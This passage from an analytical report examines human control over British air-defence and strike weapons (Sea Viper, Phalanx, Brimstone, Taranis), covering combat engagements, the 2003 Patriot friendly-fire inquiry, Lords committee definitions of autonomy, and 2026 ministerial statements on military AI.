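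HMS Dragon hit a supersonic sea-skimming target off Scotland in May 2025, a first for the Royal Navy according to a caption in *HMS Dragon went from dry dock to deployment in a week* (Allison, 2026). The test is good evidence about the missile but weaker evidence about the crew's judgement, because everyone on a test range knows that the incoming object is a target.

How much time the crew has also depends on where the radar is. A helicopter carrying one at 1,000 m could detect the same sea-skimmer from about 139 km, a distance the missile would take well over two minutes to cover at 1,000 metres a second. The navy has such helicopters, and Politis' *HMS Dragon Docks for Repairs Amid Cyprus Defence Mission* reports that Britain sent two more to Cyprus during the 2026 conflict. Even if the destroyer could not fire until her own radar found the missile, her crew could have decided what it was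 by then. The ministry's 2022 example of ship defences that must outpace human reactions is therefore less persuasive when a helicopter is on watch.

### HMS Diamond, December 2023 to April 2024

HMS Diamond was the first ship to fire Sea Viper in combat. While protecting merchant ships from the Houthis, she destroyed nine drones and a missile over four engagements.

| Date | Place | Targets destroyed | Weapon |
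|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2023 | Red Sea | One drone | Sea Viper |
| 9 January 2024 | Red Sea | Seven drones | Sea Viper for six, a 30 mm gun for one |
| 27 January 2024 | Gulf of Aden | One drone | Sea Viper |
| 24 April 2024 | Gulf of Aden | One ballistic missile | Sea Viper |

The Royal Navy's *Diamond downs drone number nine in her third action* (2024) gives the fullest account of a decision, from the third engagement. The ship's sensors picked up a drone moving from land towards the sea, and Able Seaman Shearer Rickerby tracked it. Once the team had determined that it was a threat, "the decision fell to" the air warfare officer, Lieutenant Commander Lee Funnell. The crew were warned over the loudspeakers to prepare for a launch, and the missile hit the drone seconds after launch.

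Diamond's captain, Commander Pete Evans, described the same division of work in Forces News' *Drone-killer HMS Diamond tweaked tactics to down waves of Houthi attacks*. He said the radar detects the target and passes the track to the command system, and the air warfare officers and their team then "choose which target to engage and send the missile away". In a 2023 exercise, a petty officer similarly launched the missile after receiving an order, according to the Royal Navy's *HMS Defender destroys drone in exercise* (2023).

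The attack of 9 January was the largest. Forces News (2024) and the BBC count 18 drones, but Evans remembered "30 or 40" in the air. An officer quoted in the Royal Navy's *HMS Diamond returns home from historic mission in the Red Sea* (2024) had come on watch after sunset, "when we anticipated the large-scale drone attack".

Accounts differ on how the crew operated the gun, but either way a person chose the target. The BBC says the crew operated it remotely from the operations room. Forces News, reporting on the medals, says Able Seaman Winton picked out the drone and aimed by hand, without help from targeting technology.

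The Royal Navy's *HMS Diamond recognised by US Navy* (2025) says each action lasted "a matter of seconds" after many hours on watch. That probably describes the final exchange. A slow drone could have been on the radar for many minutes before anyone had to decide whether to fire. Eight of Sea Viper's nine kills were slow drones, the kind of target for which people have the most time to make that decision.

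The exception is the missile of 24 April, which was heading for a merchant ship. It was the fastest target British forces had ever engaged. Evans credited a well-drilled crew, but he did not say who gave the order or how many seconds the crew took. The public knows less about this engagement than about any of the others, although it would be the most useful one for outsiders studying human control under pressure.

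The BBC reporter witnessed alarms for five missile launches, four of them in one night. Each time, Diamond's crew tracked the missile and concluded that it was no threat to them. Software that predicts missiles' paths may have done most of the tracking and assessment, but the crew gave the order to hold fire every time.

### The 2026 Gulf conflict

No public account reports a Sea Viper firing in the 2026 war between Iran and the US and Israel. HMS Dragon left Portsmouth on 10 March, eight days after a drone struck the RAF base at Akrotiri in Cyprus, and was away for 214 days. *HMS Dragon back home after seven months protecting Cyprus* (Forces News, 2026) reports that her radar contributed to the island's air defences and that she later gave cover to ships passing through the Red Sea. A planned multinational mission to reopen the Strait of Hormuz never began.

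Other British forces did shoot down drones. Naval Today's *UK sends destroyer known for ‘historic’ supersonic missile shoot-down to Eastern Med* (2026) credits RAF F-35B jets, and Politis reports a kill by RAF Regiment gunners. Dragon may have contributed by providing tracks for others to act on. If so, whoever decided to fire relied on a classification made on a ship, possibly many miles away.

### The Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down

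The worst mistake possible with a system like Sea Viper is destroying a friendly or civilian aircraft. British forces have lost aircraft to friendly missiles at least twice. In June 1982, during the Falklands War, the destroyer HMS Cardiff shot down a British Army helicopter with Sea Dart, Sea Viper's predecessor, and killed all four people aboard. Just before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, an American Patriot missile hit an RAF Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both men aboard. Patriot is a land-based system that does much the same job as Sea Viper.

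The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the inquiry's findings. Patriot's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The system sent an "identification friend or foe" signal and got no answer. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

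Several things had gone wrong beforehand:

- Programmers had based the computer's criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so the criteria were very broad. The inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the crew no warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used.
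- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
- The planners who wrote the return procedures had not taken the position of the Patriot batteries into account.

The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had included little on false alarms. The ministry called them fully trained and an American report quoted by Hoyle called them newly trained, descriptions that can both be true. The junior defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Caplin (2004)).

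People ordered the launch. The inquiry described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from headquarters. As on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri, a human order added little protection because the crew had no independent means of checking the computer's classification. But a delay might have saved the Tornado. The inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A pause is useful even when the operator has nothing to add, because the radar keeps collecting data.

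Some of this applies to a Type 45. Its software also sorts tracks, and its crew trains to react quickly. Friendly jets returning to an aircraft carrier must fly towards the ships the destroyer is guarding, and the radio equipment that identifies them can fail. Against a supersonic sea-skimming missile, its crew would have half the time the Patriot crew had.

Other parts apply less well to a destroyer, which normally has two large radars, data links to other ships and aircraft, and a full operations room. The Tornado was at nearly 18,000 feet, where a ship's radar could have tracked it over a long distance and recorded its flight path. A sea-skimming missile appears suddenly and at low height, as few friendly aircraft do, so the targets that leave the crew least time are generally also the least ambiguous. The risk of misidentification is highest with an object at medium height that is descending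 towards the ship, particularly if the ship's data links have failed.

Sea Viper's longer range makes the risk greater than it is for Phalanx. A 120 km radius covers about 45,000 square kilometres, and near a busy coast that area may contain airliners. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, where a person also made the decision to fire, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people.

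### The upgrade

The ministry is upgrading Sea Viper to deal with anti-ship ballistic missiles, which descend steeply and very fast. The navy put the cost at £300 million in 2023, and UK Defence Journal's *Update given on British destroyer missile upgrade* describes a later package of £405 million. The investment plan promises a first ballistic-missile capability by 2028, although Diamond had already destroyed one such missile in 2024. This is probably because Diamond's system was built mainly for other targets, and the upgrade is meant to make such interceptions dependable.

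The first stage includes a new Aster warhead and new radar software. It also changes how the command system evaluates ballistic threats and assigns weapons to them, according to Naval News' *Sea Viper evolves to add ASBM capability* (2023). Separately, the destroyers are getting 24 short-range CAMM missiles, which replace Aster 15 and leave the existing 48 cells for Aster 30. Naval News' *DSEI 2021* (2021) reports that engineers will adapt the assignment software so it can "optimise the engagement plan" for the particular threat.

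These changes may affect human control more than the new missile does. With two types of missile and eight incoming targets, there are 256 ways of choosing a type for each target, even ignoring the order and timing of the launches. No officer can compare them in half a minute. She will see the plan the software recommends and can accept it, or reject it and lose time. She can still usefully judge whether a particular track is hostile, but in a mass attack the software will mostly choose which target to deal with first.

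### Uncrewed missile ships

The Type 45s are due to start retiring in 2035. In its investment plan, the Ministry of Defence proposes to divide each destroyer's functions among several vessels. The uncrewed Type 91 would carry missiles and the uncrewed Type 94 a radar. A new warship, the Common Combat Vessel, would connect and control them. The ministry wants a prototype missile ship by 2030 and the whole air-defence system in service from the early 2030s. That may be optimistic, since Thomas (2026), in *Exposing the flaw in the UK’s Type 91 drone ships*, raised the possibility that the launcher Type 91 needs does not yet exist.

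The plan does not specify who would authorise a launch. That person would most naturally sit in the operations room of the Common Combat Vessel. While the radio links work, moving the silo to another ship would not make the decision any less human, because Diamond's air warfare officer was already in a closed room, looking at a screen and firing missiles from a silo she could not see into.

The arrangement could even give people more time. If a radar ship sailed 50 km from the main body in the direction of the threat, with its radar 30 m up, it could detect a sea-skimming missile 82 km from the main body. At 1,000 metres a second, the crew would have 82 seconds instead of 32.

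As with a drone like Taranis, the difficulty comes when the links fail or an enemy jams them. The missile ship could then hold its fire, which is safe for friendly aircraft but removes much of the fleet's defence just when it is under attack. It could instead fire at whatever met preset criteria, under authority a commander had given earlier, which would be control by parameters at ranges far beyond those of Phalanx.

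The old argument for automatic fire, that sailors could die if the response is slow, is weaker when the ship under attack has no crew. If a missile is heading for an empty Type 91, waiting for a person to decide risks an expensive ship and her missiles, which is a much weaker reason to risk shooting down an airliner. The argument is still strong when the missile is heading for a crewed ship that the Type 91 is there to protect. A sensible rule for what the Type 91 does when she loses her communications link would distinguish between these cases, but the software would then have to predict which ship the missile would hit.

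### The five questions applied to Sea Viper

1. **Who or what chooses the particular object?** In the engagements that crews have described, the air warfare team does, from tracks that software has sorted and ranked. In a mass attack their choice may amount to accepting the software's plan.
2. **When does the last human decision fall?** It falls at launch, between a few seconds and about two minutes before impact, depending on the range. If an automatic mode exists, it could fall much earlier.
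3. **What limits of area, time and target type apply?** The missile's range is a loose limit, because it can take in civilian air routes. Tighter limits would have to come from the rules of engagement and the software's criteria, both of which are secret.
4. **Can anybody stop the attack?** Before launch, yes. Afterwards the ship still sends the missile updates, so a way to divert or destroy it is technically plausible, but no public British account describes one.
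5. **What mistake could the machine make that a person might have caught?** It could classify a friendly jet or an airliner as a missile. A crew with working data links and a minute to spare has a good chance of noticing. The Patriot crew had the minute but lacked the links.

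## Whether existing weapons set a precedent: Parliament and ministers, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 a House of Lords committee held an inquiry into AI in weapons. Watts told its members that they were asking about autonomous weapons as if these were new, although British forces had relied on air defences with autonomous functions for decades. He wanted them to study how crews had worked with those systems. The same history can also support the bolder conclusion that Britain accepted autonomy in weapons long ago and has only the details left to settle.

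### The argument from precedent

The argument has four steps.

1. Some British weapons can select a particular object and attack it without a further human order. Phalanx can do this in automatic mode, and Brimstone in fire-and-forget mode.
2. Government lawyers have reviewed such weapons, the forces have kept them for decades, and ministers have accepted limits set in advance as human control.
3. A new weapon that selects targets within similar limits does not differ from them in any way that matters.
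4. A weapon like that is therefore acceptable in principle, and only its limits are open to debate.

The United States has come close to making this argument officially. Watts quotes its delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which in 2020 pointed to "substantial State practice" with autonomous functions going back decades. He also observed that the United States repeatedly argued that governments should not stigmatise autonomy in weapons, because it could reduce harm to civilians and help carry out a commander's intent.

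Consistency counts in the argument's favour. Anyone who wants to ban every weapon that selects its own targets has to either explain why a destroyer may keep a gun that does so, or accept that some crews will lose their last defence against missiles.

Legal review and long service set only a limited precedent, though. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), the government wrote that legal reviews do not "sit alone" in governing how forces use weapons, and are not simple "review and release" events. It said another review would be appropriate if an update materially changed a weapon. So approval of a missile in 2005 may not cover the same missile after a major software upgrade, let alone a new drone.

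The Royal Navy has had Phalanx since 1982, but the documented British combat use of such weapons has been on land. Public figures cover roughly 400 Brimstone missiles that the RAF fired in combat up to September 2016. Software is known to have selected the targets for about two dozen of them, or 6 per cent, all fired at Sebha on one morning. Britain has therefore learned a lot about maintaining these weapons over decades of ownership, but very little about how well they select targets.

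### Self-defence at sea and attack on land

Even a flawless record with Phalanx would be weak evidence about a weapon that attacks vehicles. A missile flying straight at a warship can be identified by its movement, but a lorry parked beside a road could belong to anyone. Civilians are seldom within a mile of the ship. Sailors may also die within seconds if Phalanx does not fire at once, whereas a crew attacking a column of vehicles can often wait and look again.

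The UK government accepts much of this. In its reply, it contrasted high-speed air defence with fighting in a city, and listed a weapon's purpose, the likely threats and the risks in its behaviour among the factors that matter. If those factors matter, Phalanx is a precedent only for weapons that crews use in similar circumstances.

Breeze (2023) instead distinguished systems by their technology. In evidence dated March 2023, Breeze argued that AI may challenge humanitarian law once armed forces use it for more than "automated lethality", and focused on how AI supplies information and shapes decisions during targeting. On this view, a gun that reacts to speed and heading is a poor precedent for software that interprets a battlefield. This is a fair warning about new technology, but it does not cover an old missile that follows fixed rules and hits a vehicle that no person selected.

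Britain bought Brimstone to attack vehicles on land, so it is hard to argue that existing weapons set a precedent only for self-defence. In the Brimstone attack at Sebha, British forces let software select the targets. But the search was short and NATO had already located the armoured vehicles, so the attack is a precedent only for doing the same thing in the same conditions.

It is tempting to stretch the conditions a little at a time, and loitering munitions make that easy. These are expendable drones that can circle over an area before diving onto a target. Watts traces them to the 1980s, when Israel developed the Harpy to find and attack enemy radars. Britain funded its own, Fire Shadow, which a consortium led by MBDA tested in Britain and Sweden between 2008 and 2011. The ministry called off a deployment to Afghanistan in 2012 because it doubted the weapon's reliability, and later cancelled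 the programme at a reported loss of £95 million.

Watts's account does not suggest that Fire Shadow chose its own targets. But a loitering munition that did so could use the same kind of search area and stored target types as Brimstone and keep searching for hours. By then, the traffic in the area might be nothing like what the crew had known at launch. Because both weapons could have the same limits on area and target type, a precedent based on "human-set limits" is too loose to be useful unless it specifies how long the weapon may search.

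### How practice can lower the standard

According to research that Watts cited to the Lords, the operation of existing weapons has already shaped how much human control people consider appropriate. Phalanx illustrates how this could happen. Engineers automate the gun because missiles are fast, and the operator is left watching a display with an override. Officials then describe this role as human control. When designers compare a new weapon with that description, a person with an override looks like the normal arrangement, even though no one ever decided that watching is enough.

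Britain did eventually put its standard of human involvement in writing. The 2011 doctrine excused automatic fire because crews had no time to respond, and by 2022 the ministry had made setting a weapon's parameters an option for human involvement in any weapon. A written standard is better than gradual, unstated change because it can be criticised. But ministers still refuse to say how crews use automatic mode, so Parliament has to debate the standard without knowing what practice it permits.

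Practice could also raise the standard of human involvement, because it includes accidents. The burst that USS Jarrett's Phalanx fired at chaff in 1991 is a good reason to keep the gun out of automatic mode when a friendly ship is behind the likely target. Watts recommended that Britain collect such lessons, since armed forces learn them only if somebody does.

### Crews as passive supervisors

Watts had already studied air-defence crews with Ingvild Bode, a researcher at the University of Southern Denmark. Their 2021 report, *Meaning-Less Human Control*, catalogued the automated and autonomous functions of air-defence systems from around the world. It also examined cases where these systems destroyed the wrong aircraft, including the airliner that USS Vincennes shot down in 1988 and the aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003.

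They found that operators had gone from actively controlling these weapons to passively supervising them. Watts told the Lords that the speed of the systems, the complexity of the tasks and the demands on operators appeared to have made deliberate control difficult in certain situations. On some occasions operators seemed to have lost track of what was happening around them and of how the system made its targeting decisions. Either loss is enough to make an override useless, because an operator has to know what is in the sky to recognise a wrong target, and how the computer classifies aircraft to tell when to distrust it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had both problems.

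Watts acknowledged one limit of the method. The catalogue relies on manufacturers' publicity, defence ministries' releases, reports by non-governmental organisations and news stories. A researcher can learn from these in general how autonomy could work in a system, but usually not whether a crew has used it that way. Official inquiries show more about what operators did in accidents. But a study of accidents cannot show how often supervision fails, because nobody holds an inquiry when an operator notices a friendly aircraft and stops the gun.

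The finding also fits some British weapons better than others. A Phalanx operator has at most nine seconds before the gun fires at a subsonic missile, and that supervision may well be nominal. HMS Diamond's crew had about two minutes to assess each Houthi missile and were far from passive.

The Lords committee wanted operators to have enough training to understand a system's limitations, and the "confidence and capacity to override decisions where necessary". The government agreed, adding only that operators would not need a software engineer's knowledge. It was considering licences for military AI operators, with regular re-certification. Training would address ignorance of how the computer works. A trained operator might also be quicker to distrust the computer, but she would still have no more than nine seconds to act.

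Extra time does not guarantee an effective check either. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, describe an American strike on a school in Iran that allegedly relied on out-of-date data. An AI algorithm reportedly identified the target, and the people overseeing it failed to catch the error. Staff who check a fixed target before a strike presumably have far longer than a gun operator, but they can still miss an error if they rely on the same out-of-date data as the software.

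### The committee's definitions and the government's refusal

The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. Its members thought the lack of a working definition made it harder for Britain to set policy on autonomous weapons and take part in international talks. Other states had adopted flexible definitions that did not depend on a particular technology, and the committee saw no good reason why Britain could not do the same.

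It proposed defining a weapon as "fully" autonomous if, after activation, it could "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention" from an operator, and as "partially" autonomous if it had "varying degrees of decision-making autonomy" in critical functions, such as identifying, classifying or engaging a target. Under the first definition, fire-and-forget Brimstone and Phalanx in automatic mode would both be fully autonomous, so the government could no longer have told Parliament that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons.

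In February 2024 the government refused to adopt these or any other official definitions "at this time". It said existing law prohibited the irresponsible behaviour that worried the committee. It also feared that campaigners and other states would treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons. With Russia at war in Ukraine, it called this a threat to British defence interests "at the worst possible time".

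Defining autonomous weapons does not oblige anyone to ban them all. The United States has had an official definition since 2012 and still has Phalanx. The fear of a ban is reasonable in that many campaigners want one, but the committee called for a prohibition only on weapons that could not comply with humanitarian law.

The refusal was also hard to reconcile with the government's repeated assurance that Britain had no "fully autonomous" weapons, which is meaningless unless the term is defined. Under the definition Britain gave the UN in 2024, no weapon that meets Britain's own standard of human involvement counts as "fully autonomous".

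The government's better objection was that the committee's definitions depended on what a system could do, regardless of the controls on it. A ban based on them might therefore cover "systems prevented from displaying any autonomous behaviour in practice" simply because of their "underlying system potential". The government named no weapon, but Brimstone is an example. The rules reported for Iraq and Syria excluded its autonomous mode, but the missile would still have counted as fully autonomous under those definitions because it was capable of searching for a target.

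That objection is sound, but it also weakens the argument from precedent. If a mode should not count against a weapon because crews never use it, it should not count as evidence of safe autonomy either. A government that wants to cite decades of experience has to say how often crews used the mode.

The easiest solution is to classify the mode instead of the weapon. A rule could then restrict fire-and-forget attacks in towns but still allow laser-guided ones. Such a rule would be harder to verify than a ban on the missile, since an inspector can count missiles in a store but cannot see which mode a crew will select. This is probably why campaigners prefer to restrict what a weapon can do.

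The committee and the government also disagreed about which human decisions count. The committee wanted human control at all stages of a weapon's life but thought it "particularly important for the selection and attacking of targets". The government maintained that involvement at any stage counts, and did not set a minimum for the attack. The committee conceded that a minimum would be difficult to set, because it would depend on the operator's training, the system's complexity and transparency, and when, where and for how long the system operates. That is a fair reason not to fix one figure for all weapons, but the ministry could still set a separate limit for each, such as a maximum search time for Brimstone.

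### The four weapons under four tests

The table classifies each mode separately. The 2017 doctrine called Phalanx automated, but most other entries are inferences from the wording of the four texts, including those for weapons the doctrine did not cover. The American column uses Directive 3000.09, the US defence department's policy on autonomy in weapons, reissued in January 2023.

| Weapon and mode | UK doctrine, 2017 | Lords committee, 2023 | US directive | UK standard, 2022 |
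|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, manual | Automated | Partially autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Met if the operator can judge the target |
| Phalanx, automatic | Automated | Fully autonomous | Autonomous, under supervision | Depends on the settings and on what else is nearby |
| Brimstone, laser only | Automated | Partially autonomous at most | Semi-autonomous | Met in most settings |
| Brimstone, laser and radar | Automated | Partially autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Met in most settings |
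| Brimstone, fire-and-forget | Automated | Fully autonomous | Semi-autonomous or autonomous | Depends on the search area and what the crew knows about it |
| Taranis, as flown | Automated | Partially autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Met if the commander can judge the image |
| Taranis, without human approval (hypothetical) | Automated, but against policy | Fully autonomous | Autonomous | Depends on the area, target criteria and length of search |
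| Sea Viper, launched on a human order | Automated | Partially autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Met if the crew can judge the target |
| Sea Viper, automatic (unconfirmed) | Automated | Fully autonomous | Autonomous, under supervision | Depends on the settings and on air traffic |

The disagreement over Phalanx's automatic mode is about the definition of "autonomous", not how the gun works. British doctrine reserved the word for machines that understand higher-level intent, so no gun could qualify. The Lords and American definitions depend on whether the weapon needs a person to act after activation. An operator's ability to override Phalanx doesn't affect its classification under those definitions, because the gun will fire if nobody intervenes.

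The phrase "lethal force" in the committee's definition is also a problem, because a gun that destroys a missile kills nobody and so may not be using lethal force. But Phalanx can also engage crewed aircraft, and it cannot reliably distinguish them from missiles. It would be odd to classify the gun as fully autonomous only when it mistakenly fires on a crewed aircraft.

The American directive shows that a government can classify the gun as autonomous and still use it. The directive lets the Pentagon field supervised weapons that defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks without the extra senior review that other autonomous weapons need, and Britain could have written a similar exception.

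Whether Brimstone's fire-and-forget mode counts as autonomous under the American directive depends on what the crew knew. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that should engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A fire-and-forget missile can qualify if the crew takes steps to make it likely that the seeker will find only those targets. At Sebha, NATO had located a particular concentration of vehicles and the crews meant to hit it, so the attack was probably semi-autonomous. If they had sent the missiles to search a valley in case it held tanks, nobody would have selected a specific group, and the same mode would have been autonomous.

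Watts's looser description of the category would make the search of the valley semi-autonomous too, since the crew would have specified "tanks" beforehand. The narrower reading is better because it distinguishes a crew that has found a tank column and made a decision about those vehicles from one that has only specified "tanks" and left the missile to detect whether any are there.

The Lords definition classes both attacks as fully autonomous. It is simpler to apply and harder to evade, but it does not distinguish a well-informed attack from a speculative one.

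The tests raise little difficulty for the Taranis drone as it was flown, because a person approved each simulated attack. Without that approval, it would have been autonomous under the American definition and fully autonomous under the Lords' definition, but only automated under the British government's definition, which was less strict than the government's policy.

When an officer orders a Sea Viper launch, the engagement is semi-autonomous under the American definitions. In a mass attack, she might accept the software's plan in a few seconds without checking a single track, and the engagement would still be semi-autonomous, because the definitions depend on whether a person acts, not on how well she is able to decide.

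The 2022 standard could take it into account, since "context-appropriate" can include time and information. But the standard does not sort weapons into classes, and a mode that meets it one day can fail the next if an airliner's route has changed. The committee's definitions would work well with this approach, although the government treated them as a rival to it. A definition based on what the machine does could identify the modes that need justification, and the standard could then be used to decide whether a particular use is justified.

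### The rules on dependable AI

The government had told the Lords that it would publish detailed rules early in 2024. *Dependable AI in Defence* (JSP 936) took longer, and its version 1.1 is dated 13 November. A Joint Service Publication (JSP) contains instructions for the whole ministry and the armed forces. The government says this one covers the governance, accountabilities, processes and reporting needed to put the 2022 policy into practice. It makes designated senior officers answerable for the responsible use of AI in their parts of the organisation.

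The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, compares the rules of Australia's allies and gives the British standard in JSP 936 as "appropriate human oversight". The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and NATO refers to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". All three standards depend largely on what counts as "appropriate". Judgement implies that somebody thinks about the decision, but oversight may consist of watching a display, the role that Bode and Watts found unreliable.

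The use of "oversight" in JSP 936 may not signal a change in policy. The document applies to AI across the ministry, including office software, for which the term is suitable. A few months earlier, the government had also told the Lords that it was committed to "meaningful human control", exercised through context-appropriate involvement. But the word "oversight" gives a commander little guidance on how much human involvement a missile needs.

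The ministry's newest safeguards apply to AI, so they may not cover Phalanx and the original Brimstone, the weapons said to set a precedent. If officials do not count these weapons as AI, the ministry could cite them as proof that it handles autonomy responsibly without applying the safeguards to them.

The ministry has meanwhile funded research on what suitable human involvement means. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from this research for a NATO research meeting, reports that the nature of human involvement and the reasons for it vary between systems and uses. The paper carries a notice that it should not be taken as present or future policy, so outsiders cannot use it to predict which uses the ministry would reject.

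### Ministers' statements in 2026

By the spring of 2026, some officials were pushing to make human involvement optional because of rapid advances in drone warfare, according to a Financial Times report quoted in *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026). Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said in the newspaper, "I always say there must be a human in the loop", but added that the forces must be able to take the person out of it. He indicated that machines might make their own targeting decisions in exceptional circumstances.

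Taken literally, his general rule is stricter than British policy, and his exception is already part of that policy, because the 2022 standard allows control through parameters alone. The officials' proposal to make human involvement optional is much more radical, because it would let a commander send out a weapon without suitable limits or supervision. Luke Pollard had ruled this out in Parliament only that April.

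Carns may have meant something between the two, such as letting a drone attack without approval when an enemy jams its link. That would depart from how the ministry treated Taranis, though possibly not from the 2022 standard. Calling such cases "exceptional" may not limit them much, because jamming is routine in Ukraine and an exception for broken links could soon cover most attacks.

The Defence Investment Plan followed in June. It does not change the 2022 standard, authorise strikes without human approval or discuss human control over weapons. In it the Ministry of Defence promises a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI", with policy frameworks on "Dependable AI" and "Responsible Use of AI". It calls these frameworks critical to keeping the trust of its own people, the government and society. The first may update or replace JSP 936, which has the same subject. The second would be the natural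 place to define suitable human involvement, but the ministry has not said it will do so.

The spending plans make a definition more urgent. The ministry has set aside £220 million for up to 24 armed autonomous drones that will fly alongside Apache helicopters by 2030. A new unit, Taskforce RAID, has £100 million for AI projects that include swarms of uncrewed systems for contested environments. One operator could approve every target for a single Taranis. But if 20 drones in a swarm each found a possible target once a minute, one operator would have three seconds to consider each target, even with perfect radio links. The ministry would then have to add people, slow the swarm or rely on parameters set in advance, for which Phalanx and Brimstone would be the obvious precedents.

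Outside scrutiny of these choices has also changed. The ministry's AI ethics panel had met six times by early 2024, and the government told the Lords that autonomous weapons were already within the panel's remit. According to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, the ministry has since replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group. The campaigners concluded that the ministry prefers experts to ethics, but the new name is weak evidence for this because ethicists can be experts too. The new group's usefulness will depend on whether it can examine real weapons and publish its advice.

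Drone Wars UK also reports that ministers exempted Taskforce RAID from "standard financial and procedural controls". Those controls do not necessarily include legal reviews of weapons, which Britain is required by treaty to carry out. They could include some of the checks in JSP 936, and the ministry should say whether they do.

Most of the ministers who made these promises have been replaced. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) records that Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister over the summer, and that Wes Streeting replaced Dan Jarvis, the defence secretary who had signed the plan's foreword. On 24 August Burnham signed an agreement that gives Britain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. A partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy followed in September.

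The Ukrainian data could be very useful to engineers, who might use it to measure how often software mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one. But Britain may also take on habits that Ukraine formed while fighting for survival. Watts warned in 2023 that British policy seemed to assume that Britain must respond in kind if its rivals built more autonomous weapons, and that this could become self-reinforcing. Those rivals are already setting precedents. Cole and Wilkinson write that a Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in that war from a weapon with no human involvement. They want Britain to adopt safeguards, including mandatory testing and more openness about how it uses military AI.

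It is unclear whether the promised frameworks have been published, and the plan sets no date for them. UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026) contains an answer that the Foreign Office minister Uma Kumaran gave on 20 October 2026 to a question about how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. She listed a UN resolution, an international process on responsible military AI and work with NATO, but mentioned neither the frameworks nor human control. Because the question was about international regulation, the omission is only weak evidence that the ministry had not yet published the frameworks.
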